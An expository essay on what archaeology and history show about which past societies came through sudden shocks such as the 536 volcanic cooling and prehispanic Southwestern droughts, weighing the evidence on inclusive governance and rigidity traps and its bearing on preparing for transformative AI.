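# What archaeology says about which societies survive sudden shocks, and what that implies for transformative AI

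## The question, and how survival and governance are read from remains

Societal resilience is the ability of a society to come through a sudden disturbance. Archaeologists, historians and anthropologists study it by comparing how past societies fared when the climate cooled abruptly, the rains failed, the sea broke through the dykes or a ruling house lost control. The distant past is useful because the long-term outcome for a Bronze Age town or a medieval kingdom has already happened and left some trace in the ground or the archives, while nobody can yet say how a country that had a crisis five years ago will look in a century.

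Several of these researchers have similarly concluded that societies that shared power, limited inequality and could change their institutions came through sudden shocks better than others. Sharing power here means inclusive governance, in which many people take part in decisions and leaders accept limits, with or without elections. A society can have one of these traits without the others. For example, a republic can share power and still have very rich senators, and a village of near equals can have customs that nobody dares to change.

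People concerned with artificial intelligence have begun to ask which societies survive sudden shocks because they expect one themselves. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and politics as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster, and rapid recent progress has made the question feel less remote. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes a shift in AI governance from only trying to prevent harms to also preparing society for those that will probably happen anyway. The benefits of this preparation spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it, and policymakers are now deciding whether to fund it. Evidence about which institutions helped in past shocks would be useful to them, if it holds up. The same paper warns that resilience could become "an empty buzzword", so it makes sense to define the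 terms first.

### What counts as coming through

A shock is an abrupt event or change, such as a flood or the cooling after a volcanic eruption, that strains a society faster than it normally adjusts. Speed matters as much as size, since villagers have time to move their houses if the sea rises a metre over a thousand years, but not if it rises that much in one night.

Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political organisation. People often die or grow poorer when a state collapses, but not always, and the definition requires neither. A society shows adaptive resilience when it survives a shock with its basic social structures intact. It might keep the same kind of ruler and the same villages but build bigger granaries. A society shows transformative resilience when it survives by building a markedly different social system.

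Researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same society depending on which outcome they look for. Imagine a valley kingdom of 20,000 people, where a king in a palace takes a share of every harvest and maintains the canals. Ten cold summers come in a row. Within a generation the palace is empty, nobody collects the tax, and the villages have formed a loose league whose elders meet each spring to divide the water. The population falls by a tenth and then recovers. Because the central state is gone for good, the case counts as a collapse and as a failure of adaptive resilience, but it counts as a success if the measure is transformative resilience or population size.

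Suppose instead that the king survives. He sends soldiers to seize the villagers' grain, and a third of the villagers starve, but twenty years later the palace, the tax and the dynasty are still there. Judged only by adaptive resilience, this is the better result. So a finding that some kind of society was "more resilient" means little unless we know what stayed the same and for whom.

### Signs of who ruled, and how

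Most ancient societies left no constitution, so archaeologists infer how they were governed from proxies, which are measurable features of the remains. The size of a plaza, for example, can stand in for how much say people had in government. In the broadest recent attempt, *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 proxies for governance and scores 40 cases from 31 polities.

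Most of the proxies are yes-or-no questions, such as whether monuments glorify a particular ruler, or whether the palace or largest elite house is more than five times the size of an average home. Others are graded. A case scores 1 if the people who made the big decisions met in a palace, 0.5 if they met in a temple or an administrative building, and 0 if they met in a council hall. Athens, for example, had a council house, while the Maya city of Tikal had throne rooms. A main plaza with less than one square metre per inhabitant counts towards autocracy, and one with about ten square metres per inhabitant counts against it. Feinman and his co-workers sort the proxies into six groups, four on how concentrated power was and two on how much access and information ordinary people had. They average each group and add up the averages, so every case scores between 0 (power widely shared) and 6 (autocratic).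 In a Field Museum (2026) account of the work, Feinman also points to pyramids with hardly any room at the top and street plans in which every road leads to the ruler's residence as signs of concentrated power.

Tombs and possessions are also clues to how a society was governed. If jade or imported metal turns up only in leaders' graves and houses, archaeologists suspect that the leaders controlled who could have it. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine had earlier combined several such signs into a corporate/exclusionary index, on which a low score means widely shared authority.

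The main weakness of the archaeological record is its bias towards the powerful. Excavators have dug far more palaces than huts, and Feinman and colleagues concede that this makes concentrated power easier to detect than inclusion. When a case lacks evidence for a proxy, as is common, they leave that proxy out and average the rest, so two cases with the same score may rest on rather different evidence. Politics must also always be inferred from physical remains. Images of a king may be missing because they were painted on cloth, which leaves no trace, rather than carved in limestone. A big plaza suits a debating assembly about as well as it suits a crowd forced by soldiers to gather and cheer.

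### Houses as a measure of wealth

Archaeologists usually use house size as a proxy for inequality and summarize its distribution with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one holder has everything). *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (Crema, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) defines the coefficient as the average absolute difference between all pairs of observations, divided by twice the mean.

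A hypothetical hamlet of five houses with floors of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 square metres would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.39. The calculation compares every house with every house, itself included, which makes 25 comparisons. The ten different pairings have gaps that add up to 580 square metres. Each pairing occurs twice, which makes 1,160, and a house compared with itself adds nothing. Dividing 1,160 by 25 gives an average gap of 46.4 square metres. Dividing that by the mean floor area of 60 square metres and halving the result gives the Gini. The Ginis of the prehistoric settlements in *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* range from 0.016 to 0.620 and average 0.209.

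The hamlet also shows how excavation can distort the Gini. If the excavators miss the largest house, the Gini of the other four is 0.22. In simulations, Crema and colleagues found that small random samples tend to understate inequality because they miss the rare very large house. But real digs aren't random. Large houses are easier to spot and more rewarding to excavate, which pushes the estimate up. If the hamlet had ten more houses of 30 square metres that nobody uncovered, its true Gini would be about 0.25, and the choice of trenches would have raised the estimate to 0.39.

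Floor area is a poor guide to wealth in a modern city, where a clerk in a distant suburb may have more room than a banker in the centre. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, argue that it worked better before industrialization, when most people earned their living in or near the home and a household that produced more needed more space. Part of their evidence is that, in their data, doubling the number of houses in a settlement multiplies its total floor area by about 2.2, very close to what models of cities predict for income.

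House sizes are a fair index of income inequality but give only a minimum for wealth inequality. In the same data, storage takes up a smaller share of the floor as houses get bigger. Ortman and colleagues suggest this is because rich households turned their surplus into coin, precious objects or favours owed, none of which needs a larger house. Archaeologists also usually can't tell owners from tenants, so six houses owned by one landlord look like the homes of six separate households.

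Local custom also complicates comparisons of house size, because some families were larger and some kept their animals indoors. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* reasonably argues that neighbours mostly shared such habits, so comparing houses within one settlement removes much of the problem. This does not always work. For Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in Turkey, *But some were more equal than others* left building size out of its comparisons because it seemed to track social differences poorly. Storage space and the objects found in each house could provide further evidence, but they are harder to obtain. *Assessing Classic Maya multi-scalar household inequality in southern Belize* used only house size because such evidence was either unavailable or would have left a much smaller sample.

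### Counting people, illness and wounds

Last, archaeologists must determine the outcome, that is, whether people stayed, starved, fought or left. The simplest approach is to count occupied settlements before and after the shock, but this fails when people regroup. If ten hamlets merge into one town for safety, the count drops to one while the population stays the same. When the town later breaks up, the count rises again, which looks like a population boom. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* warns that ignoring such shifts can lead to major misreadings.

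A popular alternative is to count radiocarbon dates. Charcoal, seeds and bone contain a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate, so laboratories can estimate their age. More people should leave more datable rubbish, so the number of dates from a region should rise and fall with its population. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* lists the three biases that the archaeologist John Rick identified when he formalised the method. People do not always create datable material at the same rate, the material does not always survive, and archaeologists do not look for it evenly. A well-funded project may take dozens of samples at one site while a rescue dig nearby takes two. Researchers often correct for this by treating dates that are close in time at one site as a single date, but then a town counts for no more than a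 farmstead. A single radiocarbon date also commonly has an uncertainty of several decades or more, so a sharp crisis can look much like a slow decline.

The sensible response is to use several measures with different sources of error. Palmisano recommends combining site counts, the estimated extent of settlements and radiocarbon totals. In the American Southwest, tree rings, which can date a roof beam to the year, support the radiocarbon evidence of a decline.

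Skeletons seem to offer more direct evidence, since hunger and disease can mark bone, but the marks take time to form. A child who dies of a fever within a week has unmarked bones, while one who survives a long illness carries the marks into old age. Healthier populations can therefore leave sicker-looking skeletons, which is the core of the osteological paradox, named after a 1992 paper. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and cites a study of medieval London in which people with healed lesions had survived longer than their peers, and people with active lesions less long. Whether a lesion had healed can thus be more informative than its presence. Comparing only lesion counts from before and after a shock could make a decline in health look like an improvement, or the reverse.

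Violence leaves weapons, defensive walls, burnt houses and injured skeletons. Counts of injured skeletons mostly underestimate it. According to *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, only 68% of victims in present-day fatal assault cases have any injury to the skeleton, and the share is far lower among people who survive an attack. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* also treats skeletal injuries as a minimum. It reports signs of trauma in up to about 10% of individuals in most Neolithic societies of Europe, compared with around 50% among the victims at sites of mass violence. Some of the small dents counted in the 10% may come from everyday accidents. Archaeologists are therefore unlikely to mistake a massacre for something else, but they could easily miss a moderate rise in fighting after a bad decade.

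### Correlations and small samples

Once researchers have scored governance and outcomes for a set of societies, they test whether the scores are correlated. A correlation, usually written r, measures how closely two things rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, along a straight line) through 0 (no such tendency) to 1. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, or one in twenty. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false. Anyone who tests twenty unrelated traits should expect about one to appear significant by chance.

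Feinman and colleagues had Gini coefficients for house size for 20 of their 40 cases. The correlation between the Gini and the concentration of power is about 0.72 (p = 0.0003). Part of this may result from how the two are measured, because the power score includes the size of the palace relative to an average house, and a huge palace also raises the Gini when it is among the houses measured. The correlation between the Gini and the exclusion of ordinary people is only about 0.22 (p = 0.35).

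With 20 cases, a measured correlation of 0.22 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60, so that second figure does not prove that inequality and popular participation are unconnected. Small samples hide real relationships in this way, and they also exaggerate the ones they reveal. A correlation must reach about 0.44 to count as significant with 20 cases, but only 0.20 with 100. A small study therefore finds a significant result only when the correlation in its sample happens to be large, and part of that size is often luck. One wrongly coded society can also change whether the result is significant.

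Even a solid correlation does not establish the cause. Inclusive governance might help a society through a famine, or a society with good soil might find it easier both to share power and to survive. Size could also explain the correlation, since small communities may be more inclusive and also have less to lose. But Feinman and his co-workers found that size explains little, since the correlation between population and autocracy in their cases is only about 0.33.

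### Stories and samples

The older debate about collapse relied largely on narrative. Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and public works until maintaining them takes more resources than it returns. Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), treated environmental damage and the failure to respond to it as major causes. A good narrative of a single case can follow events in order and show what people tried and why it failed, which a table of scores cannot do.

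A historian who knows that a city fell can find rigid priests, greedy nobles or exhausted soil in the decades before, but might have found them just as easily in cities that survived. Studying only survivors has the same flaw. The University of Arizona's *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today* describes a team's case studies of societies that adapted to the cold of the sixth century and to the Little Ice Age of the thirteenth to nineteenth centuries. Such cases can show how people adapted, but without failures for comparison they cannot show why some societies adapted and others did not.

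Researchers can try to fix this with a systematic sample, choosing societies by a rule before looking at the outcomes and asking the same questions of each. Cases that don't fit the argument then stay in the count. But reducing a century of politics to a few numbers leaves out most of the detail, and because neighbouring societies copy one another, the sample may count the same thing twice. Some samples are also less systematic than others. Feinman and colleagues chose cases that their own team knew well, mostly in Europe, Asia and North America. Their scores also measure how polities governed themselves, not how they fared under strain. To test the claim about shocks, a researcher needs a firmly dated shock that struck many societies at once, and some idea of who held power in each of them just before.

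## The volcanic cooling of 536 and other ancient climate disasters

The volcanic cooling that began in 536 is a shock of this kind. It reached much of the Northern Hemisphere within months, and researchers can date its onset to within about a year. Newfield (2018), in *The Climate Downturn of 536–50*, collects five accounts from around the Mediterranean that describe the sun growing dim, in most cases for about a year. In one, the Roman senator Cassiodorus wrote of "a winter without storms, a spring without mildness and a summer without heat". Chinese sources report frost and snow in the summer of 537.

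A large eruption cools the climate mainly through its sulphur. The ash falls within weeks, but sulphur dioxide combines with water to form fine droplets of acid, which can dim sunlight for several years if they reach the stratosphere. Some of the acid ends up in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica, where researchers can measure it. They estimate past temperatures from tree rings, because trees in cold places grow thin or frost-damaged rings in unusually cold summers.

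Peter Peregrine, who has compared how societies across the hemisphere fared in these years, counts three large eruptions, in 536, 540 and 547. The evidence is much better for the first two. In *Volcanoes, Climate, and Society*, Büntgen, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the eruption of 536 put about 19 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, roughly three times as much as Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, and that the eruption of 540 put in about 32 million, roughly five times as much as Pinatubo. Their list of the 38 most sulphur-rich eruptions between the years 1 and 1900 has no entry for 547. Newfield mentions smaller eruptions around 545 and 550. Nobody knows which volcano erupted in 536, and Ilopango in El Salvador is only a candidate for 540.

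Northern summers outside the tropics cooled by about 1.5 °C in the first year after the 536 eruption and by 1.1 °C on average over the first three years, the strongest response to any of the 38 eruptions. The eruption of 540 released more sulphur but had a weaker effect on temperature. Peregrine puts the cooling for the whole episode at 1 to 2 °C, though some places cooled more, and summers in the Altai mountains of Central Asia may have been up to 4 °C colder than modern ones. Cooling of a degree or two shortens the growing season, and Newfield notes that a sudden summer drop of even 0.5 to 1 °C can be disastrous for farming in temperate regions. Most societies of the time could survive one failed harvest, but few could survive several in a row.

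Climate researchers use the name Late Antique Little Ice Age for the cold period that began in 536. Büntgen et al. date its end to about 660, while Peregrine uses the name only for the years up to about 560.

### A natural experiment, up to a point

*The human experience of social transformation* notes that archaeologists sometimes treat past cases as long-term "natural experiments". In a natural experiment, the researcher doesn't control who gets the treatment. A volcanic eruption caused the cold of 536, so its timing had nothing to do with how anyone governed. Empires and small farming communities that had never heard of each other all faced it in the same years.

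Peregrine (2020), in *Climate and social change at the start of the Late Antique Little Ice Age*, compared temperature reconstructions with historical data and found a significant but very loose link between cooling and social disruption. Some societies changed very little despite sharp cooling, while others changed dramatically after only slight cooling. Temperature alone cannot explain these differences, so something about the societies themselves probably made them more or less vulnerable. Peregrine suggests it was the way they were governed.

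The eruption caused the cold, however, but did not determine how societies were governed, so older advantages such as good soil could still explain any link between inclusive governance and survival. The cooling also varied by region. In the simulations that Newfield cites, the veil of acid droplets was much thicker north of 50° latitude, and one study suggests that part of northeastern China became warmer. The natural experiment is therefore good evidence about how cold affects societies, but weaker evidence about whether institutions help them survive.

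### Scoring rulers and scoring change

The corporate/exclusionary index began with a puzzle about ancient Mexico and Central America. Classic Maya kings had their names and portraits carved on stone monuments, but archaeologists have not clearly identified any ruler of Teotihuacan, a city in the Valley of Mexico with close ties to several Maya kingdoms. In 1996 four archaeologists, including Peregrine and Feinman, proposed that the difference came from how leaders kept power. Exclusionary leaders restrict who takes part in politics, build a cult around themselves and secure the loyalty of other elites with exotic goods. Corporate leaders share authority with many officials, give feasts and present themselves as first among equals. Feinman's later scores for autocracy, which use palaces and plazas, come partly from the same ideas as Peregrine's index, so they are not a wholly independent check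 on it.

Peregrine scores five things from 1 to 5: how far privileges set leaders apart from followers, how recognisable leaders are as individuals, how widely they share authority, how much the society glorifies the leader rather than the group, and how tightly leaders control contact with outsiders.

The Maya, Peregrine's own example of exclusionary rule, illustrate how a society is coded. To score how recognisable leaders are, a coder collects passages about royal monuments and murals from excavation reports and histories, and files them with their sources. Two researchers read the passages and agree on a code, which for a typical Maya kingdom would be at or near 5. Teotihuacan would get a code close to 1. After coding every society, they review all the codes and invite specialists on each society to correct them. Peregrine then converts each of a society's five scores into its distance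 from the sample average, to make them comparable, and averages the results. A society's final score therefore depends partly on which other societies are in the sample.

Peregrine measures the outcome with a social change index that covers population, famine and disease, conflict, village organisation, regional organisation, and communal ritual. For each, coders compare roughly the twenty years before 536 with the twenty years after and give a 1 for no change, a 2 for some or a 3 for much. The sum runs from 6 to 18, and a high total counts as low resilience. The index therefore measures adaptive resilience, which Peregrine says he prefers to transformative resilience because it keeps existing structures in place.

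Change is harder to code than kingship, and the Maya are again an example. Many of their cities put up fewer monuments between about 535 and 595, and one scholar has argued that large areas lost over 70% of their people. But Newfield also reports that the city of Calakmul flourished in the same decades, and that in simulations Central America escaped the worst of the cooling. Peregrine's coders focus where they can on one community or region per society, so a society's score can depend heavily on which one they pick. It is also unclear how they should score Calakmul, since a scale from "none" to "much" has no separate score for growth.

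### Participation against strict norms

One of Peregrine's earlier tests, *Political participation and long-term resilience in pre-Columbian societies* (2017), compared 21 societies over the century before and the century after 15 natural disasters. Societies that encouraged political participation at several levels of hierarchy held up better in population, regional organisation and communal ritual. Peregrine warned that the sample was small and not random, and that the data were coarse.

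A year later, in *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, he expanded the comparison to 33 societies and 22 climate-related disasters, and compared participation with a rival explanation. Some psychologists argue that societies that firmly enforce strict social norms cope best with disasters. This is plausible, because people used to obeying common rules may find it easier to ration food or repair a dyke together. Most specialists in disaster response instead expect societies to do well when local people have a say and can adjust quickly to what they see around them.

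Peregrine measured a society's strictness by averaging several proxies, such as the standardisation of its houses and pottery and the prominence of its communal rituals, including rites of passage. Strictness did not correlate significantly with how societies fared, but participation did. Peregrine concluded that societies allowing more participation appeared to be more resilient.

The evidence for participation is stronger here than the evidence against strict norms. Strictness is hard to measure from physical remains, because uniform pots can come from a strict society or from a single busy workshop, and a harsh rule about marriage or theft may leave no trace. If the measure is mostly noise, it won't correlate with anything, even if strict norms were very useful. With 33 cases, a correlation also has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.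 The 2017 and 2018 samples probably share many cases, so the two results may be closer to one finding than two.

In another 2018 analysis of archaeological cases, Peregrine tested four explanations of why conflict rises after a climate disaster. Polities might lose the tax revenue they need to keep order. Existing inequality might lead people to fight over what is left. Migrants might crowd into a few settlements. Finally, leaders who tightly control access to power might use violence to keep the goods with which they reward their allies. The evidence supported only this last explanation. Exclusionary rule predicted conflict but inequality did not, which makes it harder to treat inclusive governance and low inequality as one package.

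### The test on the cold of 536

In 2021 Peregrine applied his two indices to 20 societies that had lived through the cooling after 536, looking for lessons about nuclear winter. Climate models suggest that a regional nuclear war with about a hundred small warheads would cool the planet by about 1 °C and cut sunlight by about as much as the sixth-century eruptions did. Twelve of the societies came from a standard world sample in Seshat, a database of coded information about past societies. Three came from his own earlier research, and he chose five more to fill geographic gaps.

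More exclusionary societies tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.465 between the two indices (one-tailed p < .020). All six separate measures of change correlated in the same direction, although only conflict was significant on its own (p < .034).

Peregrine then controlled for political hierarchy, which he defines as the number of levels of administration above the local community, from 0 to 5. An independent village has 0, and a large empire has several. Hierarchy might affect both how exclusionary a society is and how well it holds together, and so distort the comparison. He therefore used a partial correlation, which removes from each score whatever hierarchy predicts and correlates what is left. In effect, this compares societies with similar numbers of levels.

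Controlling for hierarchy made most of the correlations stronger. Population (p < .008), village organisation (p < .024), regional organisation (p < .007) and ritual (p < .004) all became significant. Conflict, previously the only significant separate measure, no longer was. The first analysis may have missed a real relationship because it didn't control for hierarchy, which Peregrine had found to matter in his earlier studies. But no separate measure is significant in both analyses, and with 20 societies, two or three unusual ones can cause such a reversal.

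### How much the correlation can carry

A correlation of 0.465 means that differences in governance statistically account for about 22% of the differences in social change. The other 78% reflects everything else, including luck and coding errors. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 0.03 to 0.75. Governance may therefore have hardly mattered, or it may have mattered more than almost anything else could have.

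The p-value looks better than it should because the test is one-tailed and counts only correlations in the predicted direction. Peregrine justifies this by saying that he predicted the direction in advance, which is a normal defence, but the opposite result was quite possible. A ruler with full granaries and obedient officials might do more for hungry villages than an assembly could. In 536 the Korean kingdom of Koguryo sent officials to relieve drought victims, and the early chronicles of Japan mention public granaries kept for bad years. A two-tailed test allows for both directions and gives a p-value of about .04, which is only just significant.

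Testing six outcomes creates another problem. If governance had no effect and the six outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one appearing significant. A common correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives about .008. The p-value for conflict is well above this. With hierarchy held constant, the results for population, regional organisation and ritual pass, but if the p-values are also doubled to make them two-tailed, only ritual passes, and barely. This problem affects the overall index less because it is a single test.

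Three of the 20 societies had already contributed to the earlier finding, so this result isn't quite a clean replication. If the correlation were exactly the same among the other 17, its two-tailed p-value would be about .06, but the actual correlation could be higher or lower.

Dating is a more serious difficulty. When evidence could not be dated to within twenty years of 536, the coders used the best they had from within a century of that date. Evidence that coarse can make an older decline look like an effect of the eruptions. In the Swedish province of Uppland, the number of excavated settlements fell by about 75% in the sixth century, but Newfield points out that a gradual decline had begun around 300. A narrow window is also a problem, because bubonic plague reached Egypt in 541 and spread through much of western Asia and southern Europe within two years. A coder comparing a Mediterranean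 town before and after 536 would inevitably count plague deaths along with deaths from hunger. Researchers still disagree about whether the cold helped the plague to spread.

Peregrine's 2021 correlations don't account for how much each place cooled, although he had temperature reconstructions for twenty locations from his 2020 work. If the exclusionary societies in the sample happened to be in places that cooled more, some of the apparent effect of exclusionary government would be due to the cooling.

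Random errors in the codes usually weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger than 0.465. Systematic errors are more worrying, and they have at least one plausible source. Exclusionary rulers left dated monuments bearing their names, so archaeologists noticed when those rulers lost power and the monuments stopped. A council that built no monuments could have broken up in 540 without leaving a trace. Exclusionary societies may therefore look less stable partly because their troubles are easier to see.

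Peregrine also treats little change as success. Peregrine's theory is that participation makes a society flexible, and that flexible societies make small adjustments early and so avoid large ones later. The theory is coherent, but a low score for change could mean either that a society adjusted well or that the cold barely affected it.

The finding still has some value despite these objections, because three studies by the same researcher point in the same direction, and the latest examined a shock whose timing nobody could have influenced. But the 2021 result on its own is weak evidence. It makes it somewhat more likely that inclusive governance helped societies keep going, but we can learn very little from it about how much it helped.

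### Ties between groups

Peregrine explains the result through social capital, the networks and relationships that hold a community together. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds. Bonding capital connects people within one group, such as a family or a congregation. Bridging capital connects different groups in a community, such as farmers from rival clans who sit on the same irrigation committee. Linking capital connects people to those above them, such as a regional governor.

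On this account, bonding is most useful where small disasters are common, because relatives and neighbours are the first to help. A rare catastrophe overwhelms any one family or clan, so it matters more whether different groups can share information and supplies and agree on a plan. Links to higher authority are less reliable, because officials may send help to places with political influence or keep it for themselves. Much of the evidence for these distinctions comes from studies of modern disasters, including some in Bangladesh.

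Political participation probably does create bridging ties, since people from different groups who govern together have to deal with one another. Peregrine was confident enough in this idea to base policy advice on it and to predict that societies rich in bridging ties would come through COVID-19 better. But his data from 536 do not test it. The corporate/exclusionary index measures how leaders behaved and who shared authority, and none of its five variables measures ties between groups such as potters and farmers. Inclusive societies could have done better for other reasons. For instance, leaders who answered to a council might have kept more grain in common stores or spent less on palaces and war.

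A proper test would need a separate measure of ties between groups. Archaeologists could check whether ordinary pots from one quarter of a town are found in the others, or whether several villages shared a ritual building. If these signs predicted how societies fared, and adding governance barely improved the prediction, bridging ties would be the likely explanation.

### Rome's eastern provinces and northern China

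Historians' accounts of individual places add detail the scores leave out, and they do not fit the theory very well. The eastern Mediterranean under Roman rule had one of the better outcomes. According to the case study the University of Arizona describes, winter rainfall there increased from the fifth century and stayed high through the cold period. Grain farming and herding prospered, and many settlements grew larger and denser. Goods moved easily between communities, so the extra food reached people who needed it. Wealthy landowners invested in crops for the market and paid for dams and other works that helped farmers manage the water.

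The winter of 536–537 in Syria was cold enough to kill birds, and drought drove about 15,000 people into Syria from what is now Iran. John of Ephesus, a churchman who lived through the period, complained that the wine tasted of spoiled grapes. But much of the region did well over several generations, partly because it was lucky enough to get more rain, which helps farmers in a dry country.

Northern China suffered one of the worst outcomes. Newfield reports drought, frost and summer snow in 536 and 537, followed by widespread harvest failure, and sources mention famine and deaths in each year from 536 to 538. One kingdom is said to have lost 70 to 80% of its people. Chroniclers rarely had a census to work from, so this figure may mean little more than that the dead seemed to outnumber the living, but there is no reason to doubt that the famine was terrible. Just before the cold came, the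 Northern Wei dynasty, which had ruled the north for more than a century, had split into two hostile states. Historians of the period argue that poor harvests reduced the grain tax and weakened governments that were already unstable. They see the cooling as a contributor to the political turmoil, not its cause.

Emperors ruled both places, and neither was an inclusive society in any ordinary sense, though the two might score differently on Peregrine's index, particularly on how much authority local elites had. Rainfall, trade, dams and the absence of a recent civil split seem to explain the contrast better than participation does. Two cases can't refute a statistical tendency, but they show how much of the outcome could depend on things his index leaves out.

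### A collapse that came before something larger

The farmers of the Colorado Plateau, in the US Southwest, are the hardest case for a measure that equates resilience with little change. These ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples lived in scattered hamlets, moved often and relied on maize to varying degrees. In dry years they could move to higher ground, where more rain fell, but not in extreme cold, because the high fields froze first.

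Sinensky, Schachner and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate forcing, extreme cold and the Neolithic Transition*, assembled 4,886 tree-ring dates from archaeological timbers on the plateau, covering the years 200 to 800. None of the exact felling dates falls between 538 and 545, the coldest and driest part of the episode. Radiocarbon dates from the wider region also dip in those years. A fourteen-year drought began in 556. From about 584, the number of felling dates rose more than tenfold. People now lived in larger, more settled communities of many unrelated households, with better pottery, more storage and bigger communal buildings. Sinensky and his colleagues argue that the cold had broken up older ways of life based on kinship and allowed new, more widely shared institutions to form.

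This would look like a severe failure if judged by the twenty years after 536, when building was at a standstill and old traditions were interrupted, but over a century it looks like transformative resilience. In Washington State University's *How one society rebounded from ‘the worst year to be alive’*, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, who was not involved in the research, says the story makes sense to him.

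Still, the eruptions don't fully explain the collapse, since building had already begun to decline during a warm, dry spell between 526 and 532. The recovery coincided with about four decades of the most productive and stable farming weather on record in the region, so it can't be credited entirely to the new institutions. Almost any way of organising a village might have prospered in those years.

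## Drought and rigid institutions in the prehispanic US Southwest

The main archaeological case for flexible institutions comes from the late prehispanic history of the Colorado Plateau and the deserts to its south. Three farming societies there ended between about 1130 and 1450, one fairly gently and two with great suffering. Some archaeologists think the difference was due to how hard it was for each society to change.

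The Mimbres, Mesa Verde and Hohokam peoples all farmed, and none of them formed a state. The Mimbres lived in villages in southwestern New Mexico, watered floodplain fields with small canals and are best known for their painted pottery. The people of the Mesa Verde region, mostly in what is now southwestern Colorado, depended on rain-fed maize. The Hohokam lived in central and southern Arizona, many of them along the Salt River where Phoenix now stands, and dug the largest canal network in North America before Columbus.

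In dry country, narrow tree rings mostly mark drought and date it to the year. Some droughts lasted one, two or even three decades, according to Physics Today's *Unraveling the mysteries of megadrought*. Nelson, Hegmon and colleagues (2012), in *Long-Term Vulnerability and Resilience*, place an extremely dry period around 1130, when people left nearly all the large Mimbres villages. At Mesa Verde the great drought ran from 1276 to 1299. The Hohokam instead faced floods, which probably wrecked many canals in the late 1300s, when the Salt River ran higher in two separate years than it had for five centuries.

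The dates don't fit well with weather as the cause of all three endings. Field and Glowacki (2024), in *Climate and community in Central Mesa Verde*, note that people had begun to leave Mesa Verde before 1276 and that some land stayed farmable in the worst of the drought. They compared three large villages there and found that climate stress was a main reason for leaving in some instances, but that the villages did not all react to it in the same way. Kintigh and Ingram (2018), in *Was the drought really responsible*, identified climate extremes without looking at what happened next, then checked whether major transitions in seven Southwestern traditions tended to begin during them. They found no statistical support for a link in any of the seven. Droughts may still have mattered, since the test has little data for a tradition with only a few transitions, but a drought alone was clearly not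 enough to make a society collapse.

### How a rigidity trap works

Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues (2008), in *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest*, borrowed the idea of a rigidity trap from ecology as an explanation. In a rigidity trap, a tightly connected system suppresses new ways of doing things and so persists long after it has stopped working well. This resembles a forest where rangers put out every small fire. Dead wood builds up, and the fire that finally escapes them is far worse than the ones they put out.

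The Hohokam canals show how a society could get into such a trap. At first they worked very well. They irrigated more than 16,000 acres (about 6,500 hectares) of desert and protected farmers from swings in local rainfall, so the population grew and came to depend on the canals. For a long time the irrigators also belonged to an exchange network that reached across southern Arizona, so a family whose fields failed had contacts elsewhere and could move. That network broke up around 1070. People from the surrounding countryside crowded into the Phoenix area, where they used up local resources and could no longer get many of the goods they had once imported.

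By then, changing course had become very difficult. The canals started at nine natural reefs, which raised the level of the river and could not be moved. Experiments also became riskier as conditions worsened, because a hungry farmer is safer with a poor but predictable harvest than with a new method that might produce nothing. People may have been reluctant to give up what their families had worked on for generations, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. The most powerful people were often sheltered from hardship and had little reason to change anything.

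So people stayed. Skeletons from Pueblo Grande, a large Hohokam town, show anaemia, bone loss and short lives, and Hegmon and her co-workers think these conditions lasted for generations. By 1450 the canal system was no longer in use and the population had fallen greatly, probably more because people died early than because they left. An orderly move in, say, 1250 might have done far less harm, although nobody at the time could have known that.

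Excavations provide good evidence for the canals, the end of the exchange network and the poor health at Pueblo Grande, though other parts of the Hohokam region seem to have escaped such severe illness. The reluctance to change is mostly inferred. Hegmon and colleagues list six possible causes of rigidity, including isolation, attachment to tradition and attachment to place, but don't test them against one another.

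Irrigation there also lasted for about a thousand years, so it would be unfair to treat the canals as a mistake. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the canals protected people from ordinary dry years but exposed them to rare floods. Irrigation did not have to end this way. Farmers at Zuni, on the border of Arizona and New Mexico, used smaller waterworks and changed their methods as the water supply changed, and people have lived there ever since. In *Towards an antifragility framework in past human–environment dynamics*, Jaffe, Caramanica and Price (2023) argue that repeated damage from frequent floods led farmers on the coast of Peru to build better systems.

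### Scoring rigidity and suffering

If rigidity makes the eventual change harsher, the most rigid society should have had the worst ending. Hegmon and her colleagues tested this by ranking the three societies on 20 variables, from 1 (mildest or least rigid) to 3 (most severe or most rigid).

Half of the variables measure how severe the ending was. They cover how many people it affected, whether they left or died, how abruptly it happened, and whether anyone resettled the area. They also cover health, violence, and how much pottery, households, ritual and village layout changed. The Mimbres left little sign of illness or fighting. At Mesa Verde, attackers killed at least 41 people in a massacre at Castle Rock Pueblo, but health was ordinary for the region. The Hohokam had the worst health, and their defensive sites suggest that they feared attack, though there is no skeletal proof of warfare.

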